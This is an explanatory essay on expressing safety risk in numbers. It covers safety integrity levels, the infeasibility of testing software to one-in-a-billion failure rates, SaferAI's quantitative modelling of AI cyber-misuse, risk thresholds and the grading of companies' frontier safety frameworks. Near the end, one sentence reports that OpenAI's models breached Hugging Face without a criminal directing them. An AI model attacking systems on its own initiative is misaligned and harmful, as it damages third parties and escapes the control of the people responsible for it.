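Functional safety concerns equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general international standard, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The failure limits for each level depend on whether the equipment acts only occasionally or runs continuously.

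| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time it must act | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

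An engineer can work out the required SIL from the risk. Suppose the pressure in a tank gets too high once in ten years, and the owner will accept a burst no more than once in 20,000 years. The tank's relief valve must then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it has to open, which requires SIL 3. The SIL indicates how much protection the valve must provide, so a plant with a severe hazard and a SIL 3 valve may be safer than one with a milder hazard and a SIL 1 valve.

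Under the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, carmakers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), then look up its level in a table. Exposure is how often a car is in the situation where a fault would be dangerous, and controllability is how well drivers or others could avoid the harm. The table gives the same result as adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Events with lower sums need only ordinary quality management.

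A fault that locked the steering at motorway speed would be level D, because a crash could kill (S3), cars often travel at that speed (E4), and few drivers could avoid a crash (C3). A fault that most drivers could handle (C2) in the same situation would be level C. Neither rating includes an estimate of how often the fault happens. The level determines how strictly the carmaker must prevent the fault. For level D, the standard's target for random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours, but this target doesn't cover software mistakes.

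### Who may accept a risk

Regulators also need a limit on the total risk to a person. In 2001, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published guideline limits. It classed a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as generally unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means paying for further safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

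For example, 20 workers use a machine that gives each of them a one-in-5,000 chance of death per year. A guard would cut this to one in 50,000 and so prevent 0.0036 deaths a year. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £7,200 a year. A guard that costs £10,000 a year fails a simple cost-benefit test, but the company would probably still have to install it, because £10,000 isn't grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To meet its duty in this middle band, the company has to consider what each extra measure would achieve, rather than just name the band.

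The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, published in 2012, uses a risk matrix in which death or a loss of at least $10 million counts as catastrophic. The table includes the standard's example probabilities over the life of an item.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
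| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The "remote" row alone covers a thousandfold range, so this matrix has the range compression that Cox described. But its bands are mainly used to determine who may accept a risk. A programme manager may accept medium and low risks, a more senior official serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official high ones. A coarse rating can be adequate for this purpose, provided that the official also sees the evidence behind it.

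### Why testing can't show one in a billion

These probabilities work best for parts that wear out or break at random, because manufacturers can measure how often that happens. Software instead fails when a situation arises that its designers handled wrongly, and that fault has been there from the start.

In principle, a company could still measure the failure rate by running the software and waiting. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

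e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the test must be so long that a program at exactly that rate would pass it only 5% of the time:

e^(−T / 1,000,000,000) = 0.05

T = 1,000,000,000 × 2.996 ≈ 3 billion hours

That is about 342,000 years without a failure. A thousand copies running at once would need about 342 years, and the company would have to start again after any change to the program that could affect safety.

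Researchers reached similar conclusions by other methods. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run 10,000 copies for an average of 114 years to see one failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that if an assessor starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for a period without failure, such as 1,000 hours, they should be only 50% confident that it will run that long again without failing.

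Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical, because the most frequent faults appear first and the remaining ones are harder to find. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

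Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure rates, as in the fault tree for the generators. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting can still make a system more reliable, but engineers can't multiply the versions' failure rates to show that the system meets a one-in-a-billion target.

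The limit is much less severe for systems that act rarely. About 3,000 realistic demands without a failure would support SIL 3 for a shutdown system, and about 30,000 would support SIL 4. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The recommendation and the caveat are compatible if the system acts only on demand, but in continuous use SIL 4 would require at least 300 million hours without a failure.

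### Levels of rigour and their critics

Nobody could measure such low failure rates for complex software, so the standards prescribe how to develop it. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and allows manufacturers to use "development assurance" instead. This is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation, and it is more rigorous where a failure would be more severe.

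DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, requires more rigorous testing when a failure could be more severe. For Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, developers must test every condition in each decision and show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For Level C, they only have to execute every statement at least once. MIL-STD-882E likewise bases the rigour required for software on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has, without estimating a probability.

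A software level of this kind is a record of work done. An engineer who reads "SIL 3" and enters a rate of one failure per 10 million hours for the software in a fault tree is mistaking that record for a measured failure rate. Readers could misread Anthropic's ASL-3 label in a similar way.

Critics doubt that rigorous work reliably produces the intended failure rate. The US National Academies warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if ten projects used a method and all succeeded, an assessor with no other knowledge should give the next project an 11 in 12 chance of success. The remaining 8% chance that it misses its target is far too high to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

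Standards may also discourage companies from measuring software reliability where they could. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that companies need reliability figures to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that they can obtain these figures in at least one meaningful case. Standards are unlikely to require such figures because obtaining them isn't practical for every system, so a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

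Aviation's safety record is the best argument for levels of rigour. Aircraft that rely heavily on software fly safely enough to suggest that the method works, although nobody could have proved this beforehand. The record doesn't show how much each required practice contributed, and the industry also changes proven designs carefully and investigates its accidents.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a better design can sometimes support a stronger claim through simple arithmetic. Suppose a complex shutdown system fails on one in 1,000 demands, and a second system is so simple that an assessor puts the chance that it contains any dangerous fault at one in 100. If the assessor's two estimates are sound and can be treated separately, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most one in 100,000. Testing the pair as a whole would take about 300,000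 demands to support the same claim. The calculation depends on the second system being simple, so it wouldn't work with two large AI models checking each other.

### Which conditions AI meets

As with other complex software, testers can't try every input to an AI model. Development assurance depends partly on being able to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, as programmers do for aircraft software. Nobody can do this for the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour.

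AI developers therefore depend heavily on tests of the finished model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for frontier AI for this reliance. It points out that aircraft are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Developers could apply part of this lesson now, for example by recording how they chose training data to limit dangerous knowledge. But such records would have the same weakness as other levels of rigour, and a much shorter history of success.

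AI meets the condition of stable designs least well. An aircraft type may fly for 30 years, so its failures provide evidence about the aircraft still in service. By contrast, OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Cyber within three months. Evidence from one model is partly relevant to the next, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are, and AI developers have the same problem.

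An advantage of AI is that a popular model can handle more requests in weeks than any laboratory could test. If it handled 300 million similar requests without a certain kind of failure, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 100 million requests. This works only if the developer would notice every failure and if future requests resemble past ones. The evidence also arrives after release, which is too late for a failure that must never happen.

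The retailer can measure failure rates for some parts of its AI system, such as how often its servers go down or a filter misses a known type of false refund claim. But it can't break the language model down into parts with known failure rates, as a nuclear engineer can break a plant down into pumps and valves, so it has to estimate the failure rate of the model as a whole.

Only some products have fixed limits on their use. Manufacturers test an aircraft for the operating conditions in its flight manual. The retailer can similarly restrict its agent to refunds below a fixed amount and enforce this with a separate program. A general-purpose model has no such limits, because customers choose its tasks, connect it to new tools and use it in ways the developer never tested.

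The hardest condition to meet is the absence of an adversary. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers consider in these calculations, and leaves security to separate standards. Unlike bad weather, a fraudster looks for weaknesses in the retailer's agent, so one that ordinary customers would hit once in a billion requests could cause losses every day.

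## Can AI risk be expressed in numbers?

Analysts can estimate some of the events that lead from a language model to a harm, even though nobody can break the model down into parts with known failure rates. For example, they can estimate how many criminals attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has built a method on such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

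### Scenarios, factors and a baseline

The analysts start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity, existing classifications of the three give 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail. They keep combinations that are realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI, and drop near-duplicates. The nine that remain range from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

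In the second step, they split each scenario into four factors:

Expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The model estimates the chance of success from the stages an attacker has to complete, which are taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. It treats every stage as necessary, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the stage before. Small changes therefore compound. With five stages at 60% each, about 8% of attacks succeed. If AI raised each stage to 70%, about 17% would succeed. An expert who overestimated each stage by the same ten percentage points would also roughly double the estimate.

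The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. The analysts draw on case studies, police and government statistics and reports from security companies, and an expert reviews each model. To test this review, the analysts once falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, but an estimate can be badly wrong without looking wrong to an expert. The data are also poor, because attackers publish little and victims often conceal attacks. Murray and colleagues found widely different values for the same statistic in different sources.

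A hypothetical ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment, shows how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $36 million | 3.6 times |

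No single factor even doubles, but the expected loss more than triples. The marginal risk from AI is $26 million a year.

### From test scores to estimates

The fourth step is to choose evidence about what AI can do. The analysts use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and can be run on any model. Trials with human participants can be more informative, but each covers only particular models and soon goes out of date. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 exercises of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and select five from each benchmark.

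In the fifth step, they ask experts what value each factor would have if a given task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve. The answers link benchmark results to the factors in the risk model, so analysts can estimate the risk from a new AI model without consulting the experts again.

For each question, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers in a workshop and revise them. Researchers call this kind of procedure a Delphi study.

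Expressing AI risk in numbers takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. With ten factors and five tasks, an expert could be asked for 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different security experts, and had one human expert check the answers for implausible values. Most of the study's results therefore depend on an AI model's estimates of how much AI helps attackers.

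The link between benchmarks and real attacks is also weak in places. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the phishing estimates are extrapolated from hacking tasks. Phishing by amateurs is the scenario in which the study finds that current AI increases risk the most.

### Simulation and results

In the last step, a computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values to get a loss, and repeats this many times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

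Each run uses only one expert's answers. This matters because experts who expect more attackers may also expect a larger share of them to succeed. Suppose one expert predicts 100 attacks with a 2% success rate, and another predicts 300 attacks with a 6% success rate. They therefore expect 2 and 18 successful attacks, which average 10. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average success rate would give only 8.

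Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with two levels of AI. The first is the best AI of October 2025, when the leading scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second is AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The estimated risk is above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the first level, and the estimates are significantly higher again at the second. None of the four factors contributes most to the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker never contributes most.

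In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk decreases at the first level. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the decrease seems to come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty, because their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline.

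An invented example shows how this can happen. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $21 million, the mean is $5 million. If a simulated expert then gives a most likely value of $2.5 million and a range from $1.5 million to $4 million, the mean is about $2.6 million. The mean has dropped by almost half even though the most likely damage has risen by a quarter.

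In the ransomware scenario for small companies, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten.

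The human experts' results were also very uneven. Their mean loss was above the middle half of the simulated losses, so at least three-quarters of the runs gave a loss below the mean. A small share of very bad runs therefore greatly raised the expected loss, and someone who saw only the mean could mistake it for a typical outcome.

Some of the nine experts also seemed to misjudge their uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's has reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

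Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities, so they estimate inherent risk, meaning the risk before safeguards. A developer deciding whether to release a model would also have to account for its safeguards.

### Probabilities in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that combines numbers with bands, adapting a method that nuclear engineers use. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, then trace how each could lead to harm. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

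The assessors sort likelihood and severity into bands, such as tenfold ranges, instead of giving exact values. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that exact probabilities aren't suitable for new or rare events with little or no historical data. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the framework uses a ten-level risk matrix, with severity running from marginal to globally catastrophic, and calculates likelihood from three probabilities:

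P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

These bands are anchored, but multiplying three probabilities, each known only to within a tenfold band, gives a product known only to within a thousandfold range. If the true values are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the product falls in the middle tenfold band of that range only two-thirds of the time. An assessor who reports a single tenfold band for the product would therefore be overconfident.

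Coarse estimates let assessors cover more hazards. SaferAI's scenarios need so much detail that its analysts gave up some breadth, and they don't offer a figure for total risk. Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover the whole range of ways an AI system could harm society, though Murray and colleagues warn that this can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

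A developer that has estimated a risk still needs to know how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call the limit on acceptable risk a risk threshold and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

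Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add no more than 0.001 a year to the expected number of successful biological attacks that kill over 1,000 people. Analysts expect two serious attempts a year and think that 5% of them would get useful help from the model despite its safeguards. The limit then implies:

2 × 0.05 × increase in chance of success ≤ 0.001

The model is therefore allowed to raise an attacker's chance of success by at most one percentage point. This limit gives "significant help" a definition that others can check and dispute. But if the analysts expected 20 attempts instead of two, the limit would be a tenth of a percentage point. A trial as small as the one by Hong and colleagues couldn't reliably detect an increase of either size.

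Until risk estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company whose model exceeds a threshold could, for example, have to notify its board or a regulator, or test the model further.

Choosing the limit is also difficult. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators who wanted to apply an existing limit to AI could choose from values that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

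A limit's strictness also depends on what it covers. The US used to limit the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch to 30 in a million, and later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, although the stated limit more than tripled. A company's "one in 10,000" would likewise mean little unless the company specified which harms, period and models it covered.

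### How evaluators grade companies on risk tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked whether companies set such limits. It graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. A quarter of the overall score comes from the category "risk analysis and evaluation", which covers how companies define acceptable risk and turn it into measurable thresholds.

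| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

Companies did especially badly at defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. None of the twelve frameworks stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. xAI came fairly close on severity, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but this threshold doesn't limit the probability of that harm.

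All the frameworks also lacked a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. A company with neither a risk tolerance nor a standard for its safeguards can't show that they keep the risk low enough, because it hasn't defined what level of risk is acceptable.

These percentages are themselves ordinal ratings. The graders chose from seven values (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100) and averaged them using weights based on their own judgement. Rankings also vary between graders. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, partly because it covered more than the frameworks.

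The graders also have a stake in the use of numbers, because they did the work at SaferAI, which develops quantitative methods and helped G42 write its framework. But the finding that no framework stated its risk tolerance as a probability doesn't depend on their weights, and anyone can check it against the documents.

The grades may not reflect what companies do in practice, and some are out of date. For example, the study assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

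The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has demanded that laboratories state their probabilities. Outsiders would find a probability hard to check without the reasoning behind it, but it would show how much risk a laboratory's leaders believe they are taking, which words such as "severe" and "acceptable" don't.

### The case for numbers

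SaferAI's results show how numbers can expose disagreement. Both the human and the simulated experts predicted that more capable AI would increase the risk of ransomware attacks on small companies, but their estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten. If each group had only called the increase "significant", they would have seemed to agree. The numbers also show that the groups disagreed mostly about quantities, such as the number of attackers, rather than the chance of success, so researchers can look for better evidence on those quantities.

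A company can also use numbers to calculate what a safeguard is worth. In the hypothetical ransomware scenario, a safeguard that brought the chance of success back to 5% from 8% would cut the expected loss from $36 million to $22.5 million a year. One that brought attempts back to 20 from 30 would cut it to $24 million. If both cost the same, the first is the better choice. A capability threshold that triggers safeguards doesn't show how much each one reduces the risk.

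A third advantage is that events can prove a number wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when statistics show no increase. Analysts would then have good reason to review the model, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

Such tests are difficult in practice because AI and cybercrime both change quickly. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal data, an increase that should be large enough for security companies to notice. But Murray and colleagues report that one well-known gang has already switched from doing both to mostly stealing data. A trend like that could hide the predicted increase even if AI had the expected effect. Controlled trials would be a cleaner test, and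 SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before such trials begin.

Setting a numerical limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. But Koessler and colleagues point out that the limit gives the company a stronger incentive to keep the estimate low.

### The case against numbers

An assessor could lower an estimate without making any part of it look unreasonable. If a risk is the product of five factors and the assessor reduces each by 30%, the estimate falls by 83%. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different factors, bringing in outside assessors, or having regulators make their own estimates. These measures would help, but regulators would need considerable expertise to apply them.

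Bands can be manipulated too, but a reviewer who receives five numbers and the reasons for them can at least challenge each one. The greater danger is that a precise result will seem objective to people who never see how the assessors produced it.

Even honest estimates of AI risk may be poor, because there are few past incidents to base them on. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, but governments know more about attackers and society's weak points, so a company that estimates the risk alone has to guess part of the answer.

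If AI makes a type of attack more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt it. SaferAI's experts estimate AI's effect on both the number of attackers and their success rate, but the model doesn't link the two directly. An unexpected rise in the success rate therefore wouldn't automatically raise the number of attackers in the model.

Errors in testing could affect every factor at once. If a benchmark score understates an AI model's abilities, every estimate that depends on it will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that accounting for this possibility would matter more than any other factor in the calculation, but their current method assumes the test results are accurate.

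The method also tends to underestimate extreme losses, because experts give ranges for the average value of a factor, not for the worst single attack. If a few attacks do most of the damage, the simulation will probably underestimate the total, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme risks separately.

### Whether bands hide the same uncertainty

Supporters of numbers can reply that bands don't solve any of these problems. An assessor who rates a risk "medium" has the same poor data, faces the same attackers and depends on the same tests, but the label hides how uncertain the assessor is.

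AI risk estimates are uncertain, but even a wide numerical range can be useful. Suppose analysts can only narrow a risk's expected loss to between $1 million and $100 million a year, and a safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would save between $500,000 and $50 million a year. If it costs $200,000 a year, it is worth buying anywhere in that range. If it costs $5 million a year, the company needs a better estimate. A rating of "high" wouldn't help the company decide in either case.

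The reply is weaker for single figures. If the analysts report only the midpoint of that range, about $50 million, they hide as much uncertainty as a band does and give readers more reason to trust the result. Managers may also drop the range when they pass a figure on. A company that uses numbers therefore has to make sure the range reaches the people who decide.

For some risks, analysts may not be able to defend even a wide range. Loss of control, unlike ransomware, has no baseline to estimate from. An expert can always name a lowest and a highest value, but if nobody can explain why the true value should lie between them, a scenario with stated assumptions is a more honest basis for discussion.

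### Missing scenarios

If a list of hazards leaves out the worst one, better estimates for the others won't fix the omission. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central limitation of AI risk analysis. Regulators of medicines usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and mainly need to find out how common they are. With frontier AI, some possible harms may not have occurred to anyone, so nobody can give them a probability.

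Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a regular process for moving events from the third group into the second. One team writes detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision makers then combine the results, and the process starts again.

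The US government's terrorism insurance programme is a precedent for this. It asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack, described down to the street corner and wind direction. Insurers can price the damage because the scenario specifies who and what the attack would hit.

In the simplest version of their mathematics, catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a random loss. If N events occur in a period, the total loss is

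X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where Z₁ is the loss from the first event. The expected total is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss. If analysts consider only events that have already happened, they leave out every new kind of event, and with it perhaps the largest losses.

Detailed stories can seem more likely than vague ones, although each added detail makes a story less likely. This is a good reason to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend. They also expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give implausible stories little weight.

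A team can't tell from its own list how many scenarios it has missed, but two teams working independently could estimate this roughly. Suppose each team lists 40 scenarios and ten appear on both lists. Each team has found a quarter of the other's scenarios. If it has also found a quarter of all scenarios, there are about 160, and the two lists together cover only 70. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

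The analysts in SaferAI's cyber study favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, and their method gives no weight to routes to harm that the models leave out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They report that experts suggested more novel threats, including AI agents as attackers, but judged that novel scenarios probably made up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

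Seven months later, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face without a criminal directing them. The study covers only misuse by people, so it wasn't meant to predict this, and one incident doesn't show that novel scenarios make up a large part of the total risk. But anyone who had added up the study's nine estimates to get the total cyber risk from AI would have counted the risk of this kind of event as zero.

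## When is a band good enough for the decision?

A band is good enough for a decision if the company should take the same action for every risk the band could contain. In that case, the company shouldn't produce a numerical estimate, because such estimates take a lot of work and can still leave out important hazards.

### A safeguard on the example matrix

Suppose the retailer can buy a safeguard that costs $20,000 a year and removes 90% of a hazard's expected loss. The safeguard pays for itself if

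0.9 × expected loss > $20,000

which means an expected loss above about $22,200 a year. The table applies this to the bands of the retailer's matrix.

| Band | Expected loss per year | Saving from the safeguard per year | Is it worth $20,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1 to $1,000 | $0.90 to $900 | Never |
| Medium | $100 to $100,000 | $90 to $90,000 | Depends on the hazard |
| High | $10,000 to $1 million | $9,000 to $900,000 | Depends on the hazard |
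| Critical | $100,000 to $100 million | $90,000 to $90 million | Always |

The band is therefore enough to decide on low and critical hazards. Medium and high hazards can fall on either side of the break-even point, so the retailer needs more information about them.

Many schemes attach a single action to each band, but a scheme can do this and still fail the test. If the retailer required the safeguard for every high hazard, staff would find the rule easy to follow, but the retailer would pay $20,000 a year to save $9,000 on a hazard at the bottom of the band.

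The test also assumes that the assessor chose the right band. If the assessor estimates an expected loss of $100,000 but the true figure is $20,000, the safeguard isn't worth buying despite the critical rating.

### When to look further

The easiest extra information to get is the matrix score, which the assessor already has. The medium band covers scores of 4 and 5, and hazards that score 4 have an expected loss of at most $10,000 a year. If the assessor reports the score along with the word "medium", the retailer can rule out the safeguard for every hazard that scores 4.

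A rough interval can settle other cases. Suppose a hazard rated high has a 0.02 to 0.06 chance per year of causing a loss of $2 million to $4 million. Its expected loss is between $40,000 and $240,000 a year. The retailer should buy the safeguard, because even $40,000 is above the break-even point.

The refund hazard is harder to settle. With a loss of $400,000, the safeguard pays for itself only if the chance of an attack is above about 0.056 a year, or one in 18. The security team's best estimate is 0.03, but it would accept any estimate from 0.005 to 0.2. To make this decision, the team needs good evidence about whether the probability is above or below 0.056, rather than an exact probability.

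That evidence is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the team thinks there is a 75% chance that the yearly probability of an attack is 0.02, and a 25% chance that it is 0.2. At 0.02 the safeguard saves $7,200 a year, which is $12,800 less than it costs. At 0.2 it saves $72,000. The average saving is $23,400, which is more than the $20,000 cost, so without a study the retailer should buy the safeguard.

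A study that revealed the true probability would have a 75% chance of sparing the retailer a $12,800 mistake. It is therefore worth up to $9,600 if the decision lasts one year, and three times as much if it lasts three. A less reliable study is worth less. If the retailer waits for the results before buying the safeguard, it must also count any losses it might suffer in the meantime. For hazards that are clearly low or critical, a study would be worthless for this decision because no plausible result would change the retailer's choice.

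### Applying the test to the four uses

A band works best for deciding whether to permit or stop an activity. Anyone who thinks the risk at Meta's critical level is never acceptable would stop developing every model in that band. Below that level, Meta also considers a model's benefits, according to the policy that Stelling and colleagues quote, so its decision depends only partly on the band.

A band is less often sufficient for choosing safeguards, because two risks of the same size can need different controls. It is still sufficient when a safeguard is worth its cost for even the smallest risk in the band. On the retailer's matrix, a measure that removes 90% of expected loss could be required for all high hazards if it cost less than $9,000 a year. Caputo and colleagues suggest that some protections, such as security against the theft of a model's weights, might be worth requiring whatever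 they cost.

For setting priorities, a band is enough only if the budget covers every hazard in the bands it reaches and none in the bands below. A company that can afford to fix five hazards, and has exactly five critical ones, could fix those, if the fixes are about equally effective and cost about the same. If it has twelve critical hazards, it needs another way to choose among them.

Informing outsiders is the most difficult use, because readers of the same label face different decisions. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by giving different groups their own decision trees for software flaws, each a series of questions that leads to an action. In a trial, the typical answers for a critical flaw in the web software Apache Struts led to a recommendation that the supplier, who writes the fix, act immediately. The recommendation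 for an organisation that uses the software was one step less urgent, which was to apply the fix outside the normal schedule.

### What expected loss leaves out

The refund hazard has an expected loss of $12,000 a year. A 0.0002 chance per year of losing $60 million has the same expected loss and is also medium on the matrix. By expected loss alone, the $20,000 safeguard isn't worth buying for either hazard. But a $60 million loss might bankrupt the retailer. If the retailer counts losses of that size double, the second hazard has a weighted loss of $24,000 a year, and the safeguard becomes worth its cost.

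Expected loss can also hide unfairness. Suppose two hiring tools each screen 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are disabled, and each wrongly rejects 100 people. The first wrongly rejects 1% of disabled applicants and 1% of the others, while the second wrongly rejects 10% of disabled applicants and nobody else. If every wrongful rejection counts as the same loss, the tools have equal expected losses, even though the second discriminates against disabled applicants.

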